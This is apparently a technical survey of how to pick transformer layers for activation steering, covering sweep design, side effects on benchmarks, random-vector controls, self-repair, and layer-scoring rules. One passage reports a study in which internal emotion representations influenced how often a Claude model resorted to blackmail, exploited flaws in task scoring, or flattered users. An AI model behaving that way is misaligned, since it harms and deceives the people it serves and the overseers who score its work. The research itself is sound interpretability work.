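Activations usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose their average length is 20 at layer 10 and 100 at layer 25. A steering vector of length 10 is then half as long as a typical activation at layer 10 but only a tenth as long at layer 25. Most transformer blocks rescale their input to a standard length before using it, so they respond to the relative size of a change. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by 27 degrees at layer 10 and by 6 degrees at layer 25. Even if the two layers were equally good, a sweep that used length 10 throughout would make layer 10 look better, or layer 25 if a 27-degree turn were enough to break the model.

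A fair comparison uses the relative strength

η = |α|·‖v‖ / r_l

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r_l is the average length of an unsteered activation at layer l. To reach η = 0.2 in this example, the vector needs a length of 4 at layer 10 and 20 at layer 25.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used this ratio to check whether layers still differ at equal relative strength. Raj steered four models towards one behaviour and measured the effect on six others, with η fixed at 0.2. In units of probability, the average side effect was about 0.036 at a relative depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested, so depth matters even when the strength is matched. Three of the four models were also easiest to steer near a depth of 0.42, so the most effective layers may also be the ones where steering affects other behaviours most.

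### A coarse scan, then a fine one

Raj's main experiment is a good template for the sweep. It tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), refusal, hallucination and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj divided the examples for each behaviour once and used the same division for every model. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples to compute the vectors, 300 to choose the layer and strength, and 300 for the final test, but for corrigibility there were only 204, 68 and 68.

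The vectors are differences of means, computed separately at every layer. Raj rescaled the seven vectors at each layer to their average length, so that α = 1 corresponds to a typical gap between examples with and without a behaviour. The search for a layer then had two stages.

In the coarse scan, Raj tried α = −1 and α = +1 at every layer and found the layer where behaviour differed most between the two. In the second stage, Raj tried nine strengths, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, at each layer in the nine-layer window centred on that layer. Raj then chose the layer with the highest G⁺ + G⁻, where G⁺ is the largest increase in the behaviour at any positive strength and G⁻ is the largest decrease at any negative strength.

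For a 32-layer model, this takes 64 steered runs over the questions in the first stage and 72 in the second. Testing every strength at every layer would take 256. However, the coarse scan could miss a layer that works only at α = 2, and α = 1 may not be the same relative strength at every layer. This risk seems small in these four models, where the effective layers formed a single band. A model with two separate bands would need two windows.

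Adding the two gains makes sense when studying steering in general, but a developer usually wants to steer in only one direction. Suppose layer 12 can raise sycophancy by 0.05 and lower it by 0.20, while layer 14 can raise it by 0.12 and lower it by 0.15. Raj's rule selects layer 14, with a total of 0.27 against 0.25, but layer 12 is better for a developer who only wants to make the model less sycophantic.

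In Raj's sweep, the best layers for steering (numbered from zero) were 11–13 in Llama 2, 12–16 in Llama 3.1 and 13–15 in Mistral, which all have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5, which has 28, the best were 17–19. The first three models were easiest to steer at a relative depth of about 0.35 to 0.52, and Qwen2.5 at 0.63 to 0.70. Copying the middle-layer setting from a Llama model to Qwen2.5 would have missed the best layers for all seven behaviours.

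### What steering costs in other abilities

Raj fixed the layer before looking at any benchmark, then chose the steering strength. Each strength had to keep the loss of accuracy within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag), judged by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. Raj chose the strength within budget that produced the largest gain in the target behaviour, and left the model unsteered if no strength was both useful and within budget.

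Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases at each budget. Raj then froze every setting and tested it on new behaviour questions and new benchmark questions.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases where the rule chose to steer | Of these, cases that passed both tests on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

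The changes in behaviour carried over to new data. Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data, so selection error was negligible here, though it can be considerable when comparing probes. Most failures came from exceeding the permitted loss on the benchmarks. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss.

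Some of those failures probably result more from the size of the test than from steering. Suppose steering changes 2.5% of answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right, leaving accuracy unchanged. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.05/1500), or 0.58 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.1 points below zero. This harmless intervention would fail a 1-point limit on accuracy loss. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 7,700 questions. Raj also notes that the low pass rate at 1 point may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds. The selection rule adds to the failures, since steering strengths close to the limit are the most likely to qualify by luck and then fail on new questions.

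Running the benchmarks only after choosing the layer saves a lot of computation. Testing eight strengths at one layer takes about 35,000 benchmark answers, and testing them at all 32 layers would take 1.1 million. But this method passes over any layer with a slightly weaker effect and much less damage. The 1-point budget left 32 of the 56 cases unsteered, and another layer might have had a usable setting in some of them. Benchmarking the best two or three layers would take two or three times as many answers as benchmarking one, still far fewer than benchmarking all 32.

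Passing these benchmarks gave little assurance about other abilities. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10 points. The test had only 64 questions, so the fall was clearly distinguishable from zero in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average is still worrying. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by an average of 6.6%, and by more at higher relative strengths. Accuracy may have fallen more on GSM8K because each problem needs a chain of correct steps and the steering acts on every token of that chain, while the protected benchmarks need only a single choice.

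The two-choice results also carried over unevenly to free writing. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol score answers from 0 to 4 without being shown which came from a steered model. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering, as intended. Steering against refusal lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A layer where steering seems to work in both directions on two-choice questions may therefore allow control in only one direction, or neither, when the model writes freely.

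With Llama 3.1 steered against refusal, 7 of 24 answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens, as had 5 of 24 when it was steered towards hallucination. Raj removed the prompts that led to these answers before judging, which keeps the comparisons clean but makes the steered model look better than users would find it. A developer choosing a layer for deployment should count such answers as failures. Running the free-writing test on several of the best layers also makes sense, since the layer with the largest two-choice effect could be one where steering makes the text incoherent.

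### Random directions as controls

A large enough change to an activation disrupts a model, whatever the change's direction. Suppose a model refuses on 90% of two-choice questions, and adding a large vector makes it choose at random. Its refusal rate falls to 50%, which looks like a strong effect on refusal, although the vector may have nothing to do with refusing. Running the same test with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer, shows how much the refusal rate is likely to change from disruption alone.

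Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind. The first was a random vector of the same length as the real one. The second was computed from the original examples by the same method, but with the labels in each contrastive pair randomly swapped before averaging to scramble the contrast in behaviour. The third was a random vector scaled to cause about the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the real one, because a random vector of equal length might disturb the model less.

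The real vectors changed the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. The advantage was less consistent across the 109 individual settings. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls in 105 settings for random vectors of equal length, 92 for those matched on divergence, and 79 for those with swapped labels. In Llama 3.1, it exceeded that percentile for swapped labels in only 17 of 32 settings. These percentiles are rough because each setting had only 20 directions. Vectors with swapped labels may be harder to beat because they still lie along directions in which real answers differ, and some of these directions affect the two-choice result by chance. The swapped-label control is probably the best choice for a developer with time for only one extra control, because it also tests whether the labels contributed anything.

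A vector for a real but irrelevant concept is another useful control. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied how models represent jealousy and included the day of the week as a placebo. They built the weekday vector from 200 contrastive pairs, the same number they used for jealousy. If a weekday vector raises a model's judgements of jealousy as much as a jealousy vector does, the steering result means very little.

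The layer sweep should include random vectors as controls, as should the final test. Early layers can be easily disrupted, so the raw change in behaviour may be largest at a layer where any vector would have a large effect. Subtracting the average effect of the random vectors at each layer corrects for this. A few random vectors per layer are enough for a coarse scan, but the layers that reach the final comparison need more.

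### How later layers respond to a change

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that a change at layer 16 still affected activations at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31. The strength that brought activations closest to the target stayed in a similar range at all of these layers. But changing one token had only a limited effect on the model's internal state at the next token, so the intervention has to be repeated at each step to keep its effect.

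Another experiment, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), tested how long the model depends on the vector itself by adding it at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. This left in place everything the layers in between had computed. If those computations could sustain the behaviour without the vector, it should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector before the late layers removed the effect. The earliest block where subtraction left much of the effect intact was between 22 and 24 in a Qwen model and between 18 and 25 in a Llama model. The choice of intervention layer therefore depends on many layers after it, since a later layer that cancels the vector too early can undo the steering.

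Such cancellation is one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a network offset a change made earlier. Researchers first studied it by deleting components and finding that the output changed less than expected. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work that traced part of the effect to backup attention heads that become active after a deletion, and part to the rescaling step before each block. Rescaling also affects steering, because adding a vector at right angles to the activation with η = 0.5 makes the activation 12% longer, and rescaling it to the standard length then shrinks everything already there by 11%.

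*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the opposition is already present in the unaltered model. In a simple version, one component writes an amount a along some direction and a later one always writes −0.4a, leaving 0.6a. If a developer adds 1 to the first component's output, the later one writes an extra −0.4, so the total rises by only 0.6. Deleting the first component also removes the opposition, so the total falls by 0.6a instead of a. This doesn't require the model to detect the intervention. If self-repair usually works this way, its strength should be fairly predictable for a given layer and direction, and the sweep already accounts for it because it measures the final behaviour.

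Models can also recover from steering partway through an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined 146 episodes in which a model was steered off topic and then corrected itself. Internal features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary answers, and still 2.1 times as active after the correction. The recovery reduced the effect of steering without eliminating it. A sweep that scores only the first few tokens could therefore overestimate steering's effect on a complete answer.

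### One layer or several

If later layers weaken an intervention, repeating it at several layers can help. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B while it read short stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10, and they trained linear probes to predict the ratings from its activations. Adding the happiness probe's weights to the activations at a single layer, about a quarter of the way through the model, did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers detected the change at first, but it faded within a few layers. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

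Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair. Their results allow other explanations, because each layer has its own probe. If w_m is the probe at a later layer m and v is the vector added earlier, the push changes that probe's score by

Δscore = α·(w_m·v) + w_m·c

where c is the change in what the layers in between wrote. Self-repair would make the second term negative. But the first term also shrinks if the model represents happiness along a different direction at layer m, and then the score falls even though v is still fully present. The ratings did not change, so the push was certainly ineffective, but the falling probe scores alone cannot establish that later layers removed it.

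The position of the layer may matter too. Bigelow and colleagues chose it because probes worked well there, but it comes before layers 12–16, the band Raj selected with an intervention sweep in the same model. Steering at layers 7 to 14 reaches into this band, so the improvement could come from including a better layer, steering at several layers, or using more total strength. Steering only at layer 13, with the total strength matched, would help separate these explanations. The kind of vector also made a difference. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering at one layer was effective with difference-of-means vectors. These had a smaller maximum effect on the target emotion than the probe weights did, but they also changed other emotions less.

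Steering at several layers brings a danger of overshooting. Suppose the developer adds the full difference of means, of length g, at each of K layers, and a share q of any change survives from one layer to the next. After the last push, the total change is

g·(1 + q + q² + … + q^(K−1)) = g·(1 − q^K)/(1 − q)

With eight layers and q = 0.5, the activation moves about 2g, twice the intended distance. With q = 0.9 it moves 5.7g, and if nothing fades it moves 8g. To move a total of g when q = 0.9, each push should be 0.18 of the full vector. So a strength per layer that is about right for one direction can be destructive for another that fades more slowly.

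One solution is to add only what is missing. If u is the steering direction scaled to length 1 and t is the target value along it, the developer replaces h with

h + (t − u·h)·u

If the target is 4 and the activation's value along u starts at 1, the intervention adds 3 at the first layer. If the value has dropped to 3.5 at a later layer, the intervention adds 0.5 there, and if it is still 4, it adds nothing. This prevents overshoot along u itself, but the target has to be measured separately at each layer, and a value that suits an average prompt may be wrong for an unusual one.

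Overshoot does not always do visible harm. *MoRFI* (2026) reports steering at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B to recover knowledge after fine-tuning. The best strengths moved activations 1.9 to 3.9 times as far as the average difference between the two fine-tuned models, with no apparent harm to the recovery. Self-repair in later layers could explain this, but the researchers did not measure it directly. A simple approach is to start with a difference of means at the best single layer, and to add neighbouring layers only if the effect is too weak at every strength the model tolerates. To compare one layer with several fairly, the developer must tune the strength separately for each case and apply the same limit on lost abilities to both.

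### Larger models and changes to the weights

Raj's models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Bigelow and colleagues measured how a model rates a story, which may not match how it behaves. In the 2026 Anthropic study *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues examined more consequential behaviour in a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found representations of emotion concepts that influenced how often the model resorted to blackmail, exploited flaws in the scoring of its tasks, or flattered users. Steering therefore probably still works in frontier models, but the result gives no reason to expect the best relative depth to be the same as in a much smaller model.

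Testing every layer on behaviour of this kind would take a lot of compute. To detect a rise in blackmail from 5% to 10% of runs with reasonable confidence, a developer needs about 430 runs with steering and as many without. For an 80-layer model at two steering strengths, that comes to nearly 70,000 steered runs, each a long scenario. A developer can instead use a quick two-choice test to narrow the search to a few layers, then compare those layers in the realistic scenario. Including one layer that scored poorly on the quick test helps to check whether its results predict those in the realistic scenario.

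Developers can also build an intervention into the weights. Adding the same vector at every token after a layer is equivalent to adding a constant to that layer's output, so a fixed steering vector can become a permanent part of the model. Unlearning, which aims to remove hazardous knowledge, usually changes the weights more extensively. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains three consecutive layers so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in a fixed random direction, while activations on ordinary text stay close to their original values. Choosing the layers requires the same tests of target behaviour and other abilities, but each candidate needs its own training run, so testing only widely spaced layers becomes more attractive. The tests should also include a short period of further training on related text, because the knowledge may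 return quickly even if changing a layer suppresses it well at first.

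## Predicting the intervention layer without testing every layer

Testing every layer is affordable when a developer steers at one layer at a time, since a 32-layer model needs only 32 steered runs at each strength. Steering at several layers together is much more expensive to optimise, because the number of ways to choose K layers from L is

C(L,K) = L! / (K! · (L−K)!)

A 32-layer model has (32 × 31 × 30) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 4,960 possible combinations of three layers. Testing each at nine intervention strengths would take 44,640 runs. An 80-layer model has 82,160 such combinations.

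*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by scoring each layer from the activations that the developer has already collected to compute the steering vectors. Other researchers have since proposed different rules that also score layers without steering the model. All of these methods take little compute, but it is less clear how often they pick good layers.

### How far apart the two groups lie

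The simplest rule treats the steering vector as a probe. The developer projects every activation onto the steering direction and measures how well the examples with the behaviour separate from those without it. The usual measure is the discriminability index:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two groups' projections, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of those projections. If the averages are 4 and 1 and both variances are 2.25, d′ is 3/1.5 = 2.

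*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer, and that the two groups overlapped in the least steerable datasets. That result compares behaviours, but d′ may also help to compare layers. In *Predictable Steering*, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues found that d′ reliably identified the best steering layer for five multiple-choice behaviour datasets in Gemma-2-9B-IT. According to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), choosing the layer with the highest d′ also works for free writing, though its success depends on which tokens the developer uses to build the vector. This method was most reliable with activations averaged over tokens, where it recovered most of the best layer's improvement.

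*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses separation to filter layers rather than rank them. The method steers at every layer where the vector, used as a classifier on the data it came from, has an F1 score above 0.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples that are flagged). On balanced data, a classifier that labels everything positive gets 0.67, so this filter removes only layers where the vector hardly separates the groups.

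### Two scores that can disagree

LayerNavigator adds a second term to separation. Its score for a layer is

S = D + C

The first term, D, is the share of the variation along the steering direction that lies between the two groups. If the groups are of equal size and their averages are a distance m apart,

D = m² / (m² + 2(σ₊² + σ₋²)) = d′² / (d′² + 4)

On the same activations, D therefore ranks layers exactly as d′ does. The second term, C, measures consistency as the average cosine between the steering vector and each contrastive pair's difference in activations. It equals 1 if every pair differs in the same direction. The rationale for using both terms is that a difference of means applies one vector to every input, so it should work best where the groups separate clearly and the individual pairs agree with the average. D levels off as separation improves, rising only from 0.90 to 0.96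 when d′ goes from 6 to 10, so C tends to decide the ranking among layers that separate the groups well.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that this score overlooks how widely the differences are spread. Their method treats each pair's difference as a point and connects the points with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them all. The score is that total length:

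T = sum of the lengths of the tree's links

TopoSteer steers at the layers with the longest trees.

A small example shows how the two rules can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose that activations have two numbers and that four contrastive pairs give these differences:

- Layer A: (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1)
- Layer B: (1, 0), (7, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3)

The average is (4, 0) at both layers, so the steering vector is the same. D also depends on the activations themselves, but if the two members of each pair lie half their difference either side of zero, it simplifies to 16/(16 + s²), where s² is the variance of the differences along the steering vector. At layer A, the first coordinates deviate from 4 by −1, 1, 0 and 0, so s² = 0.5. At layer B, they deviate by −3, 3, 0 and 0, so s² = 4.5. The cosines are 1, 1, 0.97 and 0.97 at layer A, and 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8 at layer B.

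The four points of layer A form a diamond with sides of length √2, and the tree joins them along three of those sides. Layer B's diamond is three times as large.

| | D | C | LayerNavigator score S | TopoSteer score T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.970 | 0.985 | 1.955 | 4.24 |
| Layer B | 0.780 | 0.900 | 1.680 | 12.73 |

LayerNavigator chooses layer A and TopoSteer chooses layer B. In practice, TopoSteer first rescales each coordinate to unit variance. This changes the tree lengths to 6.7 and 8.9, but TopoSteer still chooses layer B.

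Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that T rises and D falls whenever the average stays fixed and every deviation from it grows by the same factor. The proof shows that the scores can disagree, but not which one picks the better layer for steering. The example gives some reason to prefer layer A, where the average vector represents each pair more closely. The evidence for TopoSteer therefore comes from its experiments.

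### Testing the two scores

Nguyen and colleagues tested both rules on six yes-or-no persona tasks with five models. For each task they used about 700 contrastive pairs to compute vectors and scores, and 100 other examples to measure the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. They steered at one, two or three layers, always at strength 1. As baselines, they chose layers at random or by separation alone. They also tried a version of TopoSteer that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree.

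The table gives the probability in per cent, averaged over the three numbers of layers when all the chosen layers were steered together.

| Model | Unsteered | Random layers | Separation alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer, standard | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 62.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
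| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

Separation alone did worse than random layers in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers. This is hard to reconcile with the success of d′ in Hundia and colleagues' experiments, since D and d′ rank layers identically on the same activations. Steering at several layers can't fully explain the discrepancy, because separation alone also did worse than random layers in three of the five models when only one layer was steered. The two studies used different models and may have prepared the activations differently. Until someone tests both on the same data, a developer shouldn't rely on separation alone for a new model.

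LayerNavigator did better than random layer selection in 13 of 15 combinations, so adding consistency seems to help. However, rewording the inputs can change its ranking of layers considerably.

Whether TopoSteer outperforms LayerNavigator depends on the version of TopoSteer. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer won 10 of the 15 comparisons, lost four and tied one, but those figures are for the unit-length version. The standard version, which uses the score they derive and analyse, won seven, lost seven and tied one. Choosing between two versions after seeing their results also introduces selection error.

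Most of the unit-length version's advantage over LayerNavigator comes from one model, Qwen 3B. Its average lead across all five models was 2.7 percentage points, but this falls to 0.5 without Qwen 3B. On one Qwen 3B task, conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 52%, while the unit-length version chose layers 33 to 35 and reached 85%. These are the last three of the model's 36 layers, so a rule that always steered at the end of the network would have done equally well on this task. It is also odd that the unit-length version succeeds, because once all differences have the same length, a long tree mainly indicates that they point in different directions, which is roughly the opposite of what LayerNavigator scores highly.

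The yes-or-no format also affects the tree. The answer that matches the behaviour is "Yes" in half of the pairs and "No" in the other half, which splits the differences into two clusters unrelated to the behaviour. On the one task for which Nguyen and colleagues show the full profile, removing this split left TopoSteer's top five layers unchanged. They also recommend checking what share of the tree's length comes from its longest link, since a single outlier can give a layer a high score.

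On Qwen 7B, all the rules score between 85.0% and 86.1%, close to the unsteered model. There were probably better layer choices than the ones these rules made. Nguyen and colleagues also ran W2S-Multi, a method that learns from trial steering runs which layers to use for each input, and it reached 89.0% on the same model.

A score computed on the unsteered model may also become inaccurate once the first vector is added. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, adding one layer at a time and recomputing the vectors and scores after each. With two or three layers, standard TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in four of ten comparisons and the unit-length version beat it in six, so recomputing the scores did not produce a clear winner.

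### Scoring layers with the logit lens

The scores so far use the arrangement of the activations and ignore what the model does with them afterwards. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens to bring in the model's output. For prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", the score at a layer is the share of prompts for which the lens already gives the correct token:

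A_lin(l) = (prompts whose top token at layer l is correct) / (all prompts)

Billa calls the score linear accessibility. It is the main part of his Linear Accessibility Profile, and he recommends steering at the layer where the score is highest.

The output step is roughly linear, so if we ignore the layers between the intervention and the output, adding a vector d to an activation adds about W_U·d to the logits, where W_U is the output matrix. Suppose the row of W_U for the token "Thursday" is (1, 0). A steering vector of (0, 5) adds nothing to that token's logit, while (3, 1) adds 3, even though both directions could perfectly separate prompts about Thursday from others. The ignored layers could turn the first direction into the second, so this estimate is most accurate near the end of the network.

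Billa tested the rule on five families of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. He steered at every layer and measured the increase in the probability of a target token. The last two columns of the table compare the logit-lens rule with always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last layer.

| Family | Prompts with the target answer | Largest increase in probability | Share achieved at the logit-lens layer | Share achieved at layer 24 |
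|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 10 | 0.350 | 100% | 100% |
| Word changes | 4 | 0.244 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Analogies | 3 | 0.149 | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 74 | 0.130 | 100% | 92% |
| Geography | 56 | 0.084 | 0.1% | 79% |

The rule matched or nearly matched the best layer in four of the five families. It failed on geography. The lens was most accurate there at the final layer, where it found the right token for only 28% of prompts and steering had almost no effect. In a second comparison, Billa excluded the final layer because the lens behaves abnormally there, and the rule then found the best layer for geography too. That correction is reasonable, but it depended on knowing about the anomaly in this model.

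Always using layer 24 would have achieved 79% to 100% of the best effect, so most of the rule's success comes from choosing a late layer. Billa also measured how strongly small random changes at each layer affect the output. This measure uses no information about the right answer, yet in three of the five families it correlated more closely with the steering effect than logit-lens accuracy did. The least sensitive layers were the easiest to steer. Logit-lens accuracy still correlates with the steering effect after correcting for depth, but the correlation falls from 0.78 to 0.51. This comparison is approximate because the first figure is a rank correlation and the second an ordinary one. For two of the families, the steering vectors use only three or four prompts with the target answer.

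Billa contrasts the lens with a trained probe, which exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer even though steering at early layers did nothing. For sequences, steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. The comparison shows that probe accuracy was a poor guide to where to steer here, but it is weaker evidence that the early layers held readable information about the answer. If the probe's task was to tell prompts with the target answer from the rest, as the design suggests, a probe that always answered "the rest" would have scored between 88% and 99%. AUROC would have better measured what the probe had learned.

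Using a more accurate lens did not lead to better layer choices. The tuned lens correctly predicted the best layer for geography, but the layers chosen with it for the other four families achieved between −2% and 88% of the best effect. The tuned lens corrects for differences between an intermediate layer and the output, a correction that is not applied during steering.

The logit lens may be more useful for deciding whether to steer at all. Across 24 two-answer families, those with higher peak logit-lens accuracy were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from families where both peak accuracy and the steering effect are near zero. Among families with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 or higher in the other three. Billa suggests abandoning difference-of-means steering if accuracy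 stays below 0.05 at every layer. High accuracy does not guarantee that steering will work. For the choice between "even" and "odd", accuracy reached 0.27, but steering changed the probability by less than 0.01.

The method's main limitation is that it needs a single-token answer. Sycophancy and refusal have no such answer, so the rule could point to the wrong part of the network for them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, logit-lens accuracy stayed at zero for roughly the first 70% to 80% of the layers. The lens would therefore have scored most of the layers that worked best for sycophancy and refusal in Raj's sweep of the same three families at zero. Billa steered refusal successfully in a small Llama model, but chose the layer by how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, so that experiment supports a separation score instead.

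### Agreement at the end of the prompt

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, ask less of their score. They use it to decide which layers to test, and leave the final choice to experiment. For each contrastive pair they take the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and scale it to length 1. Prompt-boundary alignment is the average cosine between all pairs of these differences:

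A(l) = 2/(N(N−1)) · Σ_(i<j) u_i·u_j

Here u_i is the i-th scaled difference, N is the number of differences, and the sum runs over every pair of them. In the toy example, layer A gets 0.96 and layer B gets 0.75, the same order as LayerNavigator gives. With many differences, the average cosine between pairs is close to the square of the average cosine between each difference and their mean, so on the same activations this score should rank layers almost exactly as LayerNavigator's consistency term does.

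The researchers tested 20 concepts, such as hedging, sycophancy and a fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In each trial, they steered the model at one layer and strength on 100 questions, and another model rated the answers for the concept and for coherence. Each search ran for 50 trials and used earlier results to choose the next layer and strength. Searching all layers took an average of 13.7 trials to come within 5% of its best result. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest alignment took 8.2, which means about 550 fewer generated and rated answers per concept. Restricting the search changed the best score by an average of only 0.16 points out of 100.

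These results are more convincing than those for the rules that pick a layer outright, because they include free writing, a large model and many concepts. Some of the saving may come simply from searching fewer layers, since the comparison was with a search of every layer. But if the 15 layers had been poor choices, the best result should have fallen. In Llama 3.3 it rose by 0.8 points, even though the search skipped four-fifths of the layers.

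Restricting the layer search noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. This happened mainly when alignment at the end of the prompt varied across layers in a different pattern from alignment during the response. The steering vectors come from response activations, so in those cases the score measures something different from the vector whose layer it is used to choose. A developer can compute both patterns before steering and search more layers if they differ.

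Robertson and colleagues also separate disagreement between prompts from disagreement between questions. If differences agree closely within a question but much less across questions, the concept's direction depends on the input. Such concepts had lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and took more trials to optimise. For them, a single vector is a compromise at every layer, and searching further over layers will gain less than it would for other concepts.

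### Where the direction stops changing

Another proposal looks at how the steering vector changes from one layer to the next. In early layers the vectors for neighbouring layers point in different directions, while in late layers they are often almost parallel. If the model finishes computing a concept and then carries it forward unchanged, the transition between the two might be a good place to intervene. The developer computes

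stability(l) = cos(v_l, v_(l+1))

and looks for the layer after which it stays high, for example above 0.95.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, examined this by steering 14 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families to explain things by analogy. In all 14, the best layer came 3 to 25 layers before the transition, with a median of 8, which does not support Xu's claim that the best layers consistently fell near it. Three of the models are Gemma base models that hardly responded to steering, so their best layers are weak evidence. In the seven instruction-tuned models, the gap was still 6 to 21 layers. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, the best layer in the sweep was 18 and the transition was at layer 28.

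A smaller test favoured layer 29 in that model, but it listed only layers 28 to 41 and relied on counts of words such as "imagine". Layer 29 had three such words, and each of the other listed layers had one or two. Xu used the full sweep for all the main results and treated stability as exploratory.

The heuristic could still serve as an upper limit on which layers to test. If the best layer reliably comes before the transition, a developer can skip testing the layers after it, which would rule out between a seventh and almost half of the layers in the seven instruction-tuned models. However, Xu tested only one behaviour, and late layers worked best for single-token answers in Billa's experiments, which suggests that the limit doesn't hold for every kind of steering.

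### When a shortcut is enough

Predicting the intervention layer saves little time when steering at one layer with a two-choice test. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, all six tasks took an average of 8.4 minutes per model with standard TopoSteer and 15.9 minutes with W2S-Multi, which learns from trial steering runs. W2S-Multi raised the average probability from 78.9% to 81.3%. A developer who can test every layer this quickly should do so.

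Predicting the layer is more useful when each test requires long answers, paid ratings or a realistic scenario with an AI agent. Even then, the evidence favours using a score to shortlist layers for testing. Alignment or LayerNavigator's score is a sensible starting point for behaviours, and the logit lens is a sensible one for single-token answers. The shortlist should be long, since the restriction that worked for Robertson and colleagues kept 15 layers.

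The same approach makes steering at several layers manageable. Narrowing 32 layers to 8 reduces the number of three-layer combinations from 4,960 to 56. Alternatively, the developer can find the best single layer, then add the best second and third layers in turn. That takes 32 + 31 + 30 = 93 runs at each steering strength, though it can miss layers that work well only in combination. Adding a layer can also make results worse, so its effect is worth checking. LayerNavigator's choices for Llama 3B reached 81.4% with two layers but 75.1% with three.

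Testing every layer is still necessary when mistakes would have serious consequences or when the behaviour, model or type of vector differs from those in the published tests. None of these scores determines the steering strength or directly measures damage to other abilities. Most of the tests used difference-of-means vectors, so they provide little evidence about trained steering vectors or changes to the weights.

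The developer can check a shortlist by also testing a few randomly chosen layers and one default layer, such as the middle layer for a behaviour or the second-to-last layer for a single-token answer. If any of these clearly beats the shortlisted layers, the score has failed to identify the best layers for that model and behaviour, and the developer should test the remaining layers too.

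## Deciding whether one layer can serve both purposes

A probe sweep takes much less compute than an intervention sweep, which is a reason to use probe results to choose the steering layer, as Bigelow and colleagues did. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that steers at the three layers where the accuracy of a probe distinguishing anger from joy increases most over the previous layer. Both choices rely on the assumption that a layer where the model clearly represents something is also a good place to change it.

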